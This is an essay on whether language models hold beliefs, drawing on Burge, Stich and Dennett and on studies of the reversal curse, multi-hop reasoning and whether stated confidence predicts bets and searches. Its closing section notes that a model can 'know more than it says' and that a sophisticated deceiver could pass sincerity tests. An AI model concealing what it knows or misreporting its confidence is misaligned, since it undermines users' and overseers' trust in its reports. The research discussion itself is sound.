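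She is right about the logic, but Burge defines a pure predicate by its function, which is to contribute to a content without being applied to a thing that the thinker has picked out. When the ape rejects the idea that food is in that container, it isn't attributing anything to the container, so the concept already seems to serve that function. Aguilera also requires that a predicate be available for general thoughts, which is stricter than Burge's definition. According to Coliva, Burge holds that the inferential structure of propositional thought may include quantifiers (words such as "every" and "some") but need not. So the dispute is partly about how much the word "propositional" should imply.

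But if rejecting a perception-like content is enough to produce the right choice, the experiments don't show whether the ape could think the same thing about a container it has never seen. Elisabeth Camp, whom Aguilera cites, argues that even higher mammals can think that a thing has a property only insofar as they have encountered it with that property.

Aguilera also doubts that animals reason across different subjects. Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth reported in 1985 that vervet monkeys seem to understand causality, transitive inference and reciprocity within their social group, but don't readily show comparable behaviour with other species or inanimate objects. If apes can exclude alternatives only in problems about physical things, their reasoning lacks the generality that Burge calls the hallmark of logic. It is fair to ask for more evidence, but a finding about vervets can't show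 that apes fail, and there is no reason to expect every kind of inference to have the same limits.

Language models readily produce general statements, metaphors and arguments on any subject, so they would appear to pass Aguilera's extra tests. But their training data is full of such sentences, so a tester looking for propositional inference would have to show that the model is following the form of an argument and not just reaching a familiar conclusion. She could give it arguments of the same form about parcels, treaties and invented objects called flibs, and make some of the conclusions absurd. Drawing the right conclusion in all of them would be much better evidence than success where the conclusion was likely anyway. She shouldn't require a perfect score, because people also reason less well when a valid argument has an unbelievable conclusion.

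### Is a belief just information with many uses?

Burge's texts partly support a looser formula, that a belief is information a system can use across many contexts. Coliva quotes a passage in which he says that propositional thought and rational inference embody a specific "context independence and generality". But he uses "context" to mean the situation in which a creature picks out a particular thing. "Cats are mammals" is independent of context in this sense because someone can think it without picking out any particular cat. It doesn't follow that they use the thought for many purposes.

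The formula also counts too many states as beliefs by Burge's standards. An animal uses what it sees to eat, find its way, mate and avoid danger, but Burge holds that its perceptions are non-propositional. He says the same of memory, anticipation and map-like representations. An animal's map of its territory might therefore guide nearly everything it does without being a belief.

The formula is closer to a distinction that Stich (1978) draws, in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, between beliefs and the states that help to produce them. (*Subdoxastic* means "below belief".) Suppose that a speaker's mind stores a rule of grammar, r, and uses it whenever she judges whether a sentence is grammatical, though she has never heard of the rule. She then comes to believe that if r holds, Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. She won't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, because the stored rule isn't available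 for that inference. A linguist who believes r probably will. Stich calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous", since with suitable further beliefs almost any belief can help lead to any other. The speaker's stored rule can lead only to a narrow range of beliefs about sentences.

Stich finds the same isolation in an experiment by Eckhard Hess. Hess showed men two nearly identical photographs of the same face, one retouched to enlarge the pupils. The men regularly found the retouched face more attractive but generally couldn't say what was different. Something in them had registered the larger pupils, but if one of them had noticed that the earlobes were enlarged, he would probably not have concluded that several features were enlarged.

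Another of Stich's criteria is access. Attentive, cooperative people who believe that p and have no reason to deceive will generally say so when asked whether p. They also become conscious of what they believe. Stich observes that toddlers can often answer "Is it so?" before they can answer "Do you believe that?" This suggests that someone testing a language model should begin with questions about the world, because the answers are the simpler kind of stated evidence. If a model plans routes as if Burundi were south of Rwanda but sincerely denies this when asked, the access criterion would give Stich reason to compare its information about Burundi to a speaker's stored grammar.

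Burge and Stich therefore use inference differently. Stich thinks that inference may well occur among states that aren't beliefs, for example in the processes that lead from the retina to a judgement of depth. So he also asks how widely a state connects with others before calling it a belief. Burge distinguishes perceptual processing from reasoning by asking who performs it. As Coliva explains, the steps within perception don't depend on the individual, whereas the individual normally makes inferences. Applying this distinction to a language model requires deciding what the individual is, which is far from obvious.

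Gareth Evans proposed a further condition, the generality constraint, which concerns the thoughts a creature can have rather than the inferences it draws. Under this constraint, anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G can also think that a is G. For example, someone who can think that Rwanda is hilly and that Burundi is small can also think that Rwanda is small. Aguilera reports that philosophers often deny that animals fully meet this constraint. A language model can combine almost any name with almost any predicate, but so can a simple program that fills blanks at random. We would count a new sentence as a new thought only if the model also handled it sensibly, for instance by recognising what would follow if it were true. So to judge whether a language model meets Evans's constraint, we also need evidence about the inferences it draws.

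### What a belief is about

We may not be able to say what a system believes, even if it has states that behave like beliefs. Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, imagines a dog, Fido, who paws at the spot where his master has buried a bone. We would naturally say that Fido believes a bone is there, though he knows nothing about what bones are for, ignores very small and very large ones, and can't tell a real bone from a well-made plastic one with the right flavour. We wouldn't say that a person so ignorant had beliefs about bones. Stich concludes that we can comfortably specify what a subject believes only if most of its related beliefs match our own. He adds that in organisms or automata, a belief-like role and a content we can express may not occur together. Fido has a state that fairly clearly plays the role of a belief, but we can't clearly specify its content. A language model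 tends to present the opposite problem. "Burundi is south of Rwanda" is an obvious candidate for what it believes, but it is unclear whether any of its states has the role of a belief.

Burge's best-known argument shows that a person can misunderstand something and still have beliefs about it. A man with arthritis in his joints tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. He is mistaken, since arthritis affects only joints, but his belief is still about arthritis. If the same man, with the same body and habits of speech, lived in a community where doctors also used the word "arthritis" for certain ailments of the thigh, he would be right when he said the same thing. But he wouldn't be thinking about arthritis, because nobody around him would have our concept of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* describes this pattern of argument and Burge's conclusion, which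 he calls anti-individualism, that what someone thinks depends partly on relations to things and people outside that person.

If Burge's argument extends to language models, two models with identical weights could have different beliefs. Suppose people on Earth wrote the training text for one, and people on a planet where "water" is the name of a different liquid happened to write the same text, word for word, for the other. Any beliefs the models have about what they call water would then differ, although the models produce the same sentences and every number inside them matches. A tester who reads "water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain" has to know where the model's words come from to know which belief the sentence could express. Burge's argument also suggests that a model that wrongly places arthritis in the thigh may still have a belief about arthritis.

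It is harder to say whether a model trained only on text stands in the right relations to anything. In *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez, 2014), Burge mentions causal relations to the physical environment and relations to other people we rely on to connect us to it. A text-only model has no senses, so its most plausible connection to the environment is through the people who wrote the text. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone can come to think about water through communication with others, but concepts such as "water" and "arthritis" ultimately depend on more basic perceptual ones. People who learn a word from others already perceive things, and it is an open question whether a system that has never perceived anything could acquire a concept in the same way.

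Goldstein and Levinstein's point that cats cause text about cats probably wouldn't settle this for Burge. In the interview, he says of perception that explanations in terms of information aren't specific enough to account for states that can be accurate or inaccurate. If that also holds for words, a causal chain from cats to a model isn't enough to make the model's states represent cats. For beliefs in logic and mathematics, Burge says the most important thing is to represent the subject matter successfully, so a text-only model's lack of senses may be less of an obstacle to beliefs about prime numbers than to beliefs about Burundi.

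### When a hearer may accept a statement

Burge also thinks that a hearer is entitled to accept a statement if she understands it and someone presents it as true, unless she has stronger reasons not to. She doesn't first need evidence that the speaker is reliable, as a rival view requires, or the ability to defend her trust with an argument. His reason, roughly, is that producing intelligible statements takes rational abilities, and that a rational source is, other things being equal, a source of truths.

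According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge later extended this work to computer-aided proofs and the problem of other minds. Computers have helped prove theorems by checking more cases than a mathematician could readily check by hand. If default acceptance extends to their output, the mathematician can be entitled to accept the result much as she would accept a colleague's. His idea about other minds is that understanding what seems to be speech can itself give us a default reason to think a mind produced it.

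In all these cases the entitlement is provisional. Alice has a reason not to rely on Bob about Burundi, because he is often wrong about such things. She might also know that a speaker is lying, or have a map that contradicts what the speaker says. With a chatbot, the reason for doubt might apply only to some subjects. A user who has caught a model inventing references has lost the default entitlement to accept the next reference it gives her, but perhaps not what it says about the capital of France.

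Someone can be entitled to accept a statement without having a reason to say that the speaker believes it. Alice may be entitled to accept from BOT that Burundi is south of Rwanda and still have no view about whether BOT believes anything. The mathematician who accepts a computer's result is in the same position. Burge's argument about other minds may give Alice a default reason to think that BOT has a mind of its own, because its replies are intelligible and look like speech. That reason is weaker if she knows that the model learned from text by millions of people, whose reasoning could account for the intelligibility of BOT's answer. This last point is an inference from Burge's view, and someone who thinks that models can reason for themselves would put less weight on it.

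### Where Burge and Dennett differ

Burge agrees with Dennett that attributing a representation has to help explain something. According to the reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge says that philosophers can contrive accuracy conditions for the states of thermostats and plants, but that these conditions don't help explain anything. Dennett says much the same about the lectern, though not about the thermostat. But Dennett thinks reliable prediction makes a system a believer, whereas Burge thinks successful explanations in psychology *reveal* kinds of state that differ in nature from one another. On Burge's view, the apes' choices are evidence that they can make propositional inferences, but it would still make sense to ask whether they really can even if every prediction came out right.

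Burge also separates accuracy from practical success. In the interview with Muñoz-Suárez, he says a perceptual state's job is "to get something right, not to get something done". An animal whose predator detector goes off too often may benefit if the false alarms make it stronger and more agile, but each false alarm is still an error. He directs this argument at Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan, who explain representation by biological function, and not at Dennett. But it also suggests that testers of language models shouldn't take success at a task, by itself, as showing that what the model believes is true, because a model can succeed because of a false belief.

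The disagreement also matters for Block's look-up machine, because Burge's account already includes a condition on how a believer works inside. A machine that only looks up replies doesn't infer anything, so on his view it would presumably have no beliefs, even if someone could predict its behavior well by attributing beliefs to it.

For a language model, Dennett would ask for a long record of predictions across varied tasks and a comparison with simpler explanations. Burge would have reason to ask for evidence that the model's reasoning depends on the form of what it represents, and for an account of how its states come to be about Burundi, prime numbers or anything else. Neither would show that the model believes in particular that Burundi is south of Rwanda, because a system could be capable of propositional thought and still have no opinion on that question, or the wrong one. Even someone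 who accepts Burge's account would have to find that out from what the model says about Burundi and what it does when the answer matters.

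## Must a stated belief show up in new tasks?

A model might say that Burundi is south of Rwanda whenever asked, yet plan routes as if it didn't know where Burundi was. One could say that it believes what it says but fails to act on it, or that it doesn't believe it at all. The choice depends on whether belief requires *transfer*, which means using information in a task other than the one in which the model stated or learned it.

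### For and against

The main reason to require transfer is that beliefs guide action together with desires. Someone who believes a bridge is closed and wants to get to work on time takes another road. If she told her colleagues that the bridge was closed but drove up to the barrier every morning, they would begin to doubt that she believed it.

What a person says is normally good evidence of what they believe, because people usually act on what they say. A language model's statements are weaker evidence. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) points out that models learn to predict what people would write, not what is true. If a sentence is common in the training text, a model will probably produce it whether or not it uses the information for anything else. For the same reason, a model's silence is weak evidence that it lacks a belief, since it might not say something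 it has inferred if people rarely write it.

On the other hand, making a sincere assertion already involves using information. To answer Alice, Bob has to remember where Burundi is, see that this answers her question and put it into words. If she asks which country a lorry enters when it crosses Rwanda's southern border, he has to use the same fact differently, though he still only talks. A plain chatbot can only produce text, so it would be arbitrary to say that none of its answers use what it has learned.

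People also often fail to apply what they know. A student may state that dividing both sides by a negative number reverses the inequality sign, and then solve −2x < 6 as x < −3. Her teacher would probably say that she forgot to use the rule, not that she didn't believe it. But if she never used it, even after a reminder, the teacher would suspect that she had only memorised a sentence. A sensible requirement therefore has to specify which failures it allows.

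### A requirement that testers can apply

One way to state the requirement is as a conditional:

> Suppose a system believes p and has a goal to which p matters. If it can notice that p matters and can do the reasoning, it should perform differently from an otherwise similar system that lacks the information that p.

A belief affects what a system does only if the system has a goal to which the belief is relevant. A person with no reason to cross a river behaves the same way whether or not she thinks the bridge is closed. Similarly, a model might leave out what it has learned about a medicine because its developer told it not to give medical advice.

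The model also has to be able to notice that p matters. A man who knows that his chemist closes early on Wednesdays may still set out at five on a Wednesday because he hasn't thought about what day it is. Similarly, a model may believe p but fail to use it if nothing in a long prompt points to the relevant fact.

Reasoning ability matters because a consequence can be too hard to work out. January 1, 2000 was a Saturday, which together with the rules of the calendar implies that January 1, 2100 will be a Friday. Many people who know both the fact and the rules couldn't work this out without pen and paper, but that doesn't suggest they doubt that the first date was a Saturday.

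Finally, the comparison with another system is necessary because a system can do the right thing for reasons other than the belief. A driver who always takes the motorway will avoid the closed bridge without having heard about the closure.

With this many excuses, someone determined to attribute a belief could explain away any failure, so the tester should check each excuse separately. She can state the goal, remind the model to look for relevant facts without saying what they are, or put p itself in the prompt. If adding p is enough for the model to do the task well, it had the goal and could do the reasoning, so its earlier failure must have come from not noticing that p mattered, not retrieving it, or not believing it.

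### Scheduling two medicines

Suppose two medicines, A and B, interact if a patient takes them within four hours of each other, and a model says so when asked. A tester gives the model the records of 100 patients who take both and asks it to write each patient's daily schedule, without mentioning the interaction. The model keeps A and B at least four hours apart in 62 of the schedules.

This number means little until the tester gives the same records to a control, a model that is otherwise similar but has no information about the interaction. Suppose that the control separates the medicines in 55 schedules, perhaps because doctors usually prescribe A for the morning and B for bedtime. The difference is then 7 percentage points. If the schedules are independent, its standard error, a measure of how much such a difference varies by chance, is

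√(0.62 × 0.38/100 + 0.55 × 0.45/100) ≈ 0.07,

or about 7 points. A gap of this size could easily arise by luck, so the schedules provide almost no evidence that the model used what it had said.

Now suppose that the control separates the medicines in only 20 schedules, because patients usually take both with breakfast. Luck can no longer plausibly explain the difference, which is 42 points with a standard error of about 6. The model's information about the interaction probably changed about 40 schedules. The model separated the medicines in 62 schedules in both cases, so the evidence that it used the information has to come from the comparison with the control.

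The control must be similar in other respects, because a generally weaker model might do worse for reasons unrelated to the interaction. When researchers implant a fact by further training, a copy of the model saved before that training is a natural control.

The 38 schedules that put A and B too close together don't show that the model lacks the belief. If a reminder to check for interactions raised the score from 62 to 95, the model had probably failed to notice that the fact mattered. It would still be a bad idea to let this model schedule anyone's doses without the reminder. A 42-point difference doesn't prove that the model has the belief, either. If the documents used to teach the model about the interaction also included the instruction "take A in the morning and B at night", it might have learned this routine without learning the reason for it. The tester could then ask what might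 explain the symptoms of a patient who took both at breakfast, since the routine alone would be of little help in answering.

### How much transfer is enough?

Under a lenient requirement, a stated belief would have to show up in at least one new task. This would rule out little beyond a system that can only repeat one sentence. A model that had learned two sentences about A and B could meet it.

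A stricter requirement would be that the belief shows up in most tasks of comparable difficulty. The tester can judge difficulty by how often the model uses other information in the same kind of task. If it acts on other drug interactions in 80 out of 100 similar schedules, it should act on this one about as often. If it acts on any of them in only 30, its failures are probably due to the difficulty of the task.

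The strictest requirement would be that a belief in p transfers to every consequence of p, and no human meets it. Every proposition has infinitely many consequences, and most of them are too long for anyone to read in a lifetime. People also miss consequences that they want to know. Under this requirement, nobody would count as believing the rules of chess, because the rules determine whether White can force a win and nobody has worked out the answer.

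The second requirement seems right for ordinary purposes. When Alice learns that Bob believes the bridge is closed, she expects him to act on this whenever he is going that way and paying attention. If a model passes only the lenient test, an observer can still report what it does, but should name the tasks in which the information affects its behavior.

### Facts that work in one direction

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues reported a now well-known failure of transfer. They invented some celebrities and fine-tuned models (trained them further on a smaller set of texts) on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The sentences always put the name first for 30 of the facts and the description first for another 30, with 30 paraphrases of each fact. When a question followed the order of the training sentences, the largest GPT-3 model produced the right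 name 96.7 per cent of the time and the right description 50 per cent of the time. When the question reversed the order, its accuracy was about zero. Given the description of Barrington's film, the models assigned her name no higher a probability than another celebrity's.

A model that has learned "A is B" often fails on "B is A", which Berglund and colleagues named the *reversal curse*. They found signs of it with real people too. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79 per cent of cases, but could name the celebrity from the parent in only 33 per cent. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him when asked who her son was. OpenAI might have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals, so they also tested Llama-1 models, which had had no such training. These models were also much better at naming the parent than the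 celebrity.

Poor reasoning doesn't excuse the failure, because the models can infer "B is A" when "A is B" is in the prompt.

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, found the same asymmetry in model editing, which changes a chosen fact in a model's weights without retraining the whole model. They made edits such as "Paris is the capital of England" and then asked for the capital of England. In tests added later on Llama 3 8B with the editing method AlphaEdit, the model reproduced 98.45 per cent of the edits in the original direction but answered only 0.88 per cent of the reversed questions correctly. It got 30.24 per cent right on yes-or-no questions such as whether the capital of England is Paris, but a general tendency to say yes would also raise this score, since "yes" was always the right answer. When the researchers put the new fact and some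 examples in the prompt instead of editing the weights, the model answered 51.78 per cent of the reversed questions correctly.

Later work showed that the curse depends on how a model learns. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, scored about 80 per cent on a reversal task where Llama scored zero. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues reduced the problem by training models on text in both directions while keeping names intact.

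Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, showed that a model can avoid the reversal curse without seeing the reversed facts. They trained 27 small models on facts about 1,000 invented families. For half the families, they left out every statement naming someone's father or mother, which the models could work out from the other relations. All the models learned the training facts perfectly. Only some of those trained with a strong penalty on large weights, which discourages memorising, also supplied the missing parents almost without error. None of those trained with a weak penalty did.

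Inside a successful model, Kim and colleagues found what they call a bilinear structure. Each person corresponds to a list of numbers, or vector, and each relation r to a table of numbers, or matrix, Mᵣ. The score sᵀMᵣo, a single number, is close to 1 if o stands in that relation to s and close to 0 if not. A single number doesn't change when it is transposed, so

sᵀMᵣo = oᵀMᵣᵀs.

If M represents "husband", the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped therefore represents "wife", and one set of numbers can answer questions in both directions. Multiplying the matrices for "husband" and "mother" gives a matrix for "father". When Kim and colleagues edited a model of this kind to give a woman a new husband, the model's answers about his wife and the children's father tended to change too. The edit also worked on models that still had the curse, but it almost never carried over to these related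 facts and was more likely to change facts it should have left alone.

Every model answered questions about the training facts correctly, so those questions couldn't have separated the two groups. The groups differed only on new tasks, which is a good argument for requiring transfer. But these were small models trained on a tidy artificial world, and Kim and colleagues leave open whether large commercial models contain anything similar.

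A model can also answer correctly in both directions without drawing both answers from the same stored fact. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to fill in hidden words, which raised their scores on reversed questions about invented celebrities from near zero to 45 per cent in one set-up and 86.4 per cent in another. If the training never hid the name that the reversed question asks for, the score fell back to zero. The models' internal representations of a fact and its reverse were far apart, as if the two were stored separately. The researchers looked only for linear connections between them, so they may have missed a more complicated one.

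A model with the reversal curse may lack the belief, or it may have trouble retrieving it. The evidence on invented celebrities fits the second explanation better. According to Kim and colleagues, *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) suggests the same, because models that can't produce the name unaided can pick it from a list. The list contains the name, so the model may be able to go from Barrington to her film, which is the order it learned. A question that mentions only the film doesn't include that cue.

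But this failure goes well beyond ordinary forgetting. People find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards, but Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as stark as a score of zero. In tasks that mention only the film, the model does no better than one that was never trained on anything about Barrington. The failure can be excused because the model can't detect that the fact is relevant, but that excuse applies to every task of this kind. The model's information then starts to resemble Stich's stored rule of grammar, which a speaker can use for one purpose but not for others. An observer could reasonably say that the model has a belief about Barrington that it can use only when someone mentions her.

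The edited models are a worse case, because they also have an old answer to the reversed question. Xu and colleagues found that after most kinds of edit, the original answer remained much more probable than the new one. A model that says Paris is the capital of England, and also that the capital of England is London, has contradicted itself. That may count against attributing the belief to it, apart from its failure to retrieve the new fact.

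### Combining facts learned separately

Many tasks require combining facts. A model that has learned that drug A interacts with drug B won't protect a patient taking a branded tablet unless it also recalls that the tablet contains B and combines the two facts.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested whether models can combine facts learned from separate documents. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked the models which city Russ's spouse was born in. The models recalled the individual facts perfectly. They answered the combined question fairly well when they could write out the steps, but no better than chance when they had to answer at once, even though their training included hundreds of other combined questions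 with immediate answers.

This failure doesn't show that the models didn't believe the two facts, because they used both when they could write out their reasoning. Models can also sometimes combine facts without writing out any steps. Balesni and colleagues got better results when the two facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. In another experiment, they taught Llama 3 8B an invented fact, such as a fictional person's favourite programming language, then asked a question that also required a real-world fact it might already know, such as who created that language. It answered about 20 per cent of these questions correctly without writing out any steps. It knew the real-world fact only about 65 per cent of the time, so its score was roughly a third of what it would have been if it had always combined the facts it knew.

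A model can also answer correctly without using the information being tested. It may correctly name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born just because "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" often appear together. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, therefore excludes questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training. This serves much the same purpose as the control in the medicines example.

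In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) examined when small models learn to combine facts silently. They trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. Some people also appeared in statements that combined two facts, such as the birthday of one person's friend. With the best mixture of training texts, a model correctly answered 76 per cent of two-step questions about people in this group who weren't in its question-answering training. For people who had appeared only in single-fact biographies, it correctly answered 1 per cent of two-step questions, though it got 82 per cent of the simple questions about them right. None of the nine mixtures raised this group's two-step score above 2 per cent. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models had learned associations about particular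 people rather than a general way of combining facts. Even for people in the combined statements, the models correctly answered only 1 or 2 per cent of three-step questions.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, looked for the cause inside a small model trained on symbols. A model computes its answer in a series of layers. In the spouse example, the early layers would work out that Russ's spouse is Hay, and the later ones would have to find Hay's birthplace. The model could do this only if training had required it to combine the second fact, Hay's birthplace, with another fact. If that fact had appeared only by itself in training, the later layers had learned to pass on an answer found by the earlier layers, not to look one up.

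Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model already has the knowledge. Their first remedy doesn't quite prove this. They gave the later layers extra training on single facts, in the form those layers would need, and the scores improved substantially, but this may just have stored each fact a second time. Their second remedy, running the model's computation through the same layers twice, is more convincing. The second pass could use whatever the first had used, so the model could reach the same facts at the point where it needed them, and it then combined facts of every kind they tested.

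This suggests that testers shouldn't treat a model's failure to combine facts in a single step as evidence that it lacks either belief. If a tester uses brand names to find out whether a model believes that A and B interact, they should let it write out its reasoning and check separately that it knows what the tablets contain. If the model states both facts correctly in its reasoning but still schedules the two tablets together for most patients, a failure to retrieve the facts can't explain those schedules.

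## Do a model's stated probabilities predict its decisions?

Someone who thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of rain will normally say so when a friend asks, and will be more likely to carry an umbrella than someone who puts the chance at 10 per cent. A degree of belief should determine both what a sincere speaker reports and, together with the payoffs, what a rational agent chooses. If a model's stated probabilities don't help predict its choices, we have little reason to treat them as its degrees of belief.

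### From a probability to a bet

Suppose a bet gains r points if an event occurs and loses 1 point if it doesn't. Someone who gives the event a probability of p can expect to win, on average,

p × r − (1 − p)

points. This is positive when p is greater than 1/(r + 1). So anyone who cares only about average winnings should accept the bet when their degree of belief is above that threshold, which is 1/3 for r = 2 and 1/20 for r = 19.

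Suppose a model reads the transcript of a Werewolf game and gives a 60 per cent probability that a player called Jamie is a werewolf. In a new conversation about the same transcript, a tester offers it a bet at r = 2 that Jamie is a werewolf, and the model declines. At its stated probability, the bet would have gained it an average of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 = 0.8 points.

Perhaps "60 per cent" was just a plausible thing to say, and nothing in the model corresponds to it. The model may instead be averse to losses, though to justify this refusal it would have to weigh a lost point more than three times as heavily as a gained one. Its developers may have trained it to steer people away from gambling. It may have arrived at a lower number when it reread the transcript, or got the arithmetic wrong. A tester would need many more decisions to tell these explanations apart.

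A model is calibrated if about 60 per cent of the events it rates as 60 per cent likely happen, and likewise for other probabilities. It can be well or badly calibrated whether or not it acts on its estimates.

### Three ways to measure a model's confidence

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, discuss three ways to estimate how confident a model is. Researchers can ask the model to state its confidence as a number, ask it the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer, or look at the probability it assigns to the token "Yes" when asked whether, say, David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. Keeling and Street doubt that any of these methods reliably measures a model's degrees of belief, even if it has them.

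Keeling and Street object to stated probabilities because a program draws each token at random, so the number a model reports is one of several it could have reported. This seems a reason to ask more than once rather than to ignore the answer. They themselves say that if a model's reports cluster around 95 per cent over 100 trials, we could plausibly infer that it is about 95 per cent sure. But they want an explanation of why the reports should reflect the model's confidence at all.

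Answer frequencies depend on settings that the user chooses. One of these, the temperature T, makes a model's choice of tokens more or less predictable. The model first computes a score xₖ for each possible token, then turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(xₖ/T) / Σᵢ exp(xᵢ/T).

A model that answers "yes" 80 per cent of the time and "no" the rest at a temperature of 1 would answer "yes" 94 per cent of the time at 0.5 and 67 per cent at 2, though its confidence presumably hasn't changed. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, typically 1, and sampling from the full range of tokens. Even then, how often a model gives an answer can differ from how confident it is in that answer. A person who is 70 per cent sure that Fincher directed a film would probably name him every time she was asked for her best guess.

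Token probabilities have a different problem, because they belong to words rather than propositions. A model can agree by saying "Yes", "sure" or "absolutely", so the probability of "Yes" alone understates how likely it is to agree. A researcher could add up the probabilities of all the words for agreement and divide by the total for agreement and disagreement. But that leaves out "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the claim. It is unclear how to combine a 70 per cent chance of saying "Yes" with a 12 per cent chance of saying "probably". The probabilities also change with the wording of the question.

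### Bets, searches and challenges

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) used all three methods in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* to test whether models act on their confidence. (They first released the paper in November 2025 as *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*.) They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small).

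In the first experiment, the models bet on 366 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, such as whether an AI company would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. All the questions had opened after the models' training data ended. Pal and colleagues measured each model's confidence, then gave it $100 and the market's probability, m, which works as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event occurs. (A price of 1/3 is equivalent to a bet at r = 2.) A model that wants to maximise its average winnings should put everything on the side that it thinks is underpriced. Pal and colleagues also asked for bets that maximise the average logarithm of the model's money, which calls for more caution. If the model's probability p is above m, it should then stake a fraction

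(p − m) / (1 − m)

of its money on "yes". At p = 0.6 and m = 1/3, this comes to $40.

Each model bet at most 79 per cent of the time on the side that its stated or token-based confidence favoured. The GPT models often bet against their own confidence in more than half of cases. When the models had to maximise the logarithm, most of them placed bets that were, on average, further from the best bets given their own confidence than staking nothing would have been.

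The stronger models understood the task. When Pal and colleagues offered mispriced bets on a fair coin, GPT-4o and both Gemini models staked exactly the right amount, and only Gemma took the wrong side. One worked example in the coin prompt listed a stake of $13.30 on "no" instead of the $40 the formula gives, but an error like this would affect the size of a bet, not its direction.

A more serious problem is that the models saw the market's probability only when they bet, and that number is evidence. A model that had said 60 per cent might reasonably lower its estimate on learning that the market's was 33. If it moved only part of the way towards 33, it should still bet on "yes", but with a smaller stake. If it adopted the market's figure, it would have no reason to prefer either side, and its bets might match its earlier confidence about half the time. Neither adjustment explains why a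 model would bet against its earlier confidence more often than not. Each model also tended to choose the same side under both goals, with a correlation of about 0.9, so the mismatches weren't random. Some other consistent habit, such as backing the market's favourite, might have guided the bets.

The betting prompt told the models to form their own estimate before betting. Comparing each bet with that estimate would have shown whether the model bet against a probability it had just given or simply gave a different probability in a new conversation. Only the first is a clear case of saying one thing and doing another.

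In the second experiment, the models answered 400 trivia questions and could use a search tool. The prompt said the tool would give reliably correct answers and told the models to search only if they were unsure. Without assuming that any particular level of confidence counts as "unsure", Pal and colleagues divided each model's answers into ten groups by confidence and checked whether it searched less often as confidence rose. They scored this from +1 (always less often) to −1 (always more often). Most scores were positive but well short of +1. Mistral's stated probabilities and Llama's token probabilities had almost no relation to when the models searched.

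In the third experiment, models were told that their answers were wrong. A model that acts on its confidence should defend the answers it is surest of. On the same scale, GPT-4o mini scored 0.88, GPT-4o 0.84, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.56 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44, averaged over four sets of questions. These scores use token probabilities.

Llama's score depended heavily on how Pal and colleagues measured its confidence. On one set of factual questions, it was −0.89 when they used token probabilities and +0.64 when they used answer frequencies. A tester would conclude from the first score that Llama gave up the answers it was surest of, and from the second that it mostly defended them. At least one of the measures must be a poor indicator of whatever made Llama give way.

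Across the experiments, a model's calibration correlated only weakly with how consistently it acted on its confidence, at 0.17 on average. The correlation with accuracy was higher, at 0.51. Stated probabilities were much better calibrated than token probabilities but predicted behaviour less well on average, though Pal and colleagues didn't use every measure in every experiment.

Pal and colleagues offer two explanations of the gap and think both probably contribute. Their measures may not capture the confidence a model acts on, or a model may have no fixed confidence that it uses for such decisions. The Llama result favours the first explanation, while the betting results fit either.

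### What a report must do to explain a choice

Pal and colleagues told the models what to maximise, then compared their bets with the best ones. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, assume much less. They don't assume they know a model's preferences, and they allow for some randomness in its choices. They ask whether any stable preferences could explain its decisions if the probabilities it states were its real degrees of belief, and they derive two conditions.

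The stated probability must include all the information about the outcome that the model's decisions reveal. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30 per cent chance of having heart disease, then diagnoses it in 40 of them. If 30 per cent of the diagnosed patients and 30 per cent of the others turn out to have the disease, the decisions add no information to the stated probability. If instead 50 per cent of the diagnosed patients have it and only 17 per cent of the others do, the model used information about the patients that its stated probability left out. Yamin and colleagues describe such a model as knowing more than it says.

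The second condition is that, as the model's stated probability of illness rises, its choices shift towards those that are worth more if the patient is ill. This condition is necessary because a model that reported random numbers and made random diagnoses would satisfy the first one.

Yamin and colleagues prove that a model meets both conditions exactly when some nearly rational agent who really has the stated degrees of belief would produce the same pattern of reports, decisions and outcomes. But they say that passing the tests is closer to failing to refute the reports than to proving them sincere, since a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also pass.

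On this approach, the model that refuses a bet on Jamie at 60 per cent has not yet failed either condition, because it may just be cautious. It would fail the first if its refusals helped to predict who the werewolf was even after accounting for its stated probability, and the second if it accepted such bets *less* often as that probability rose.

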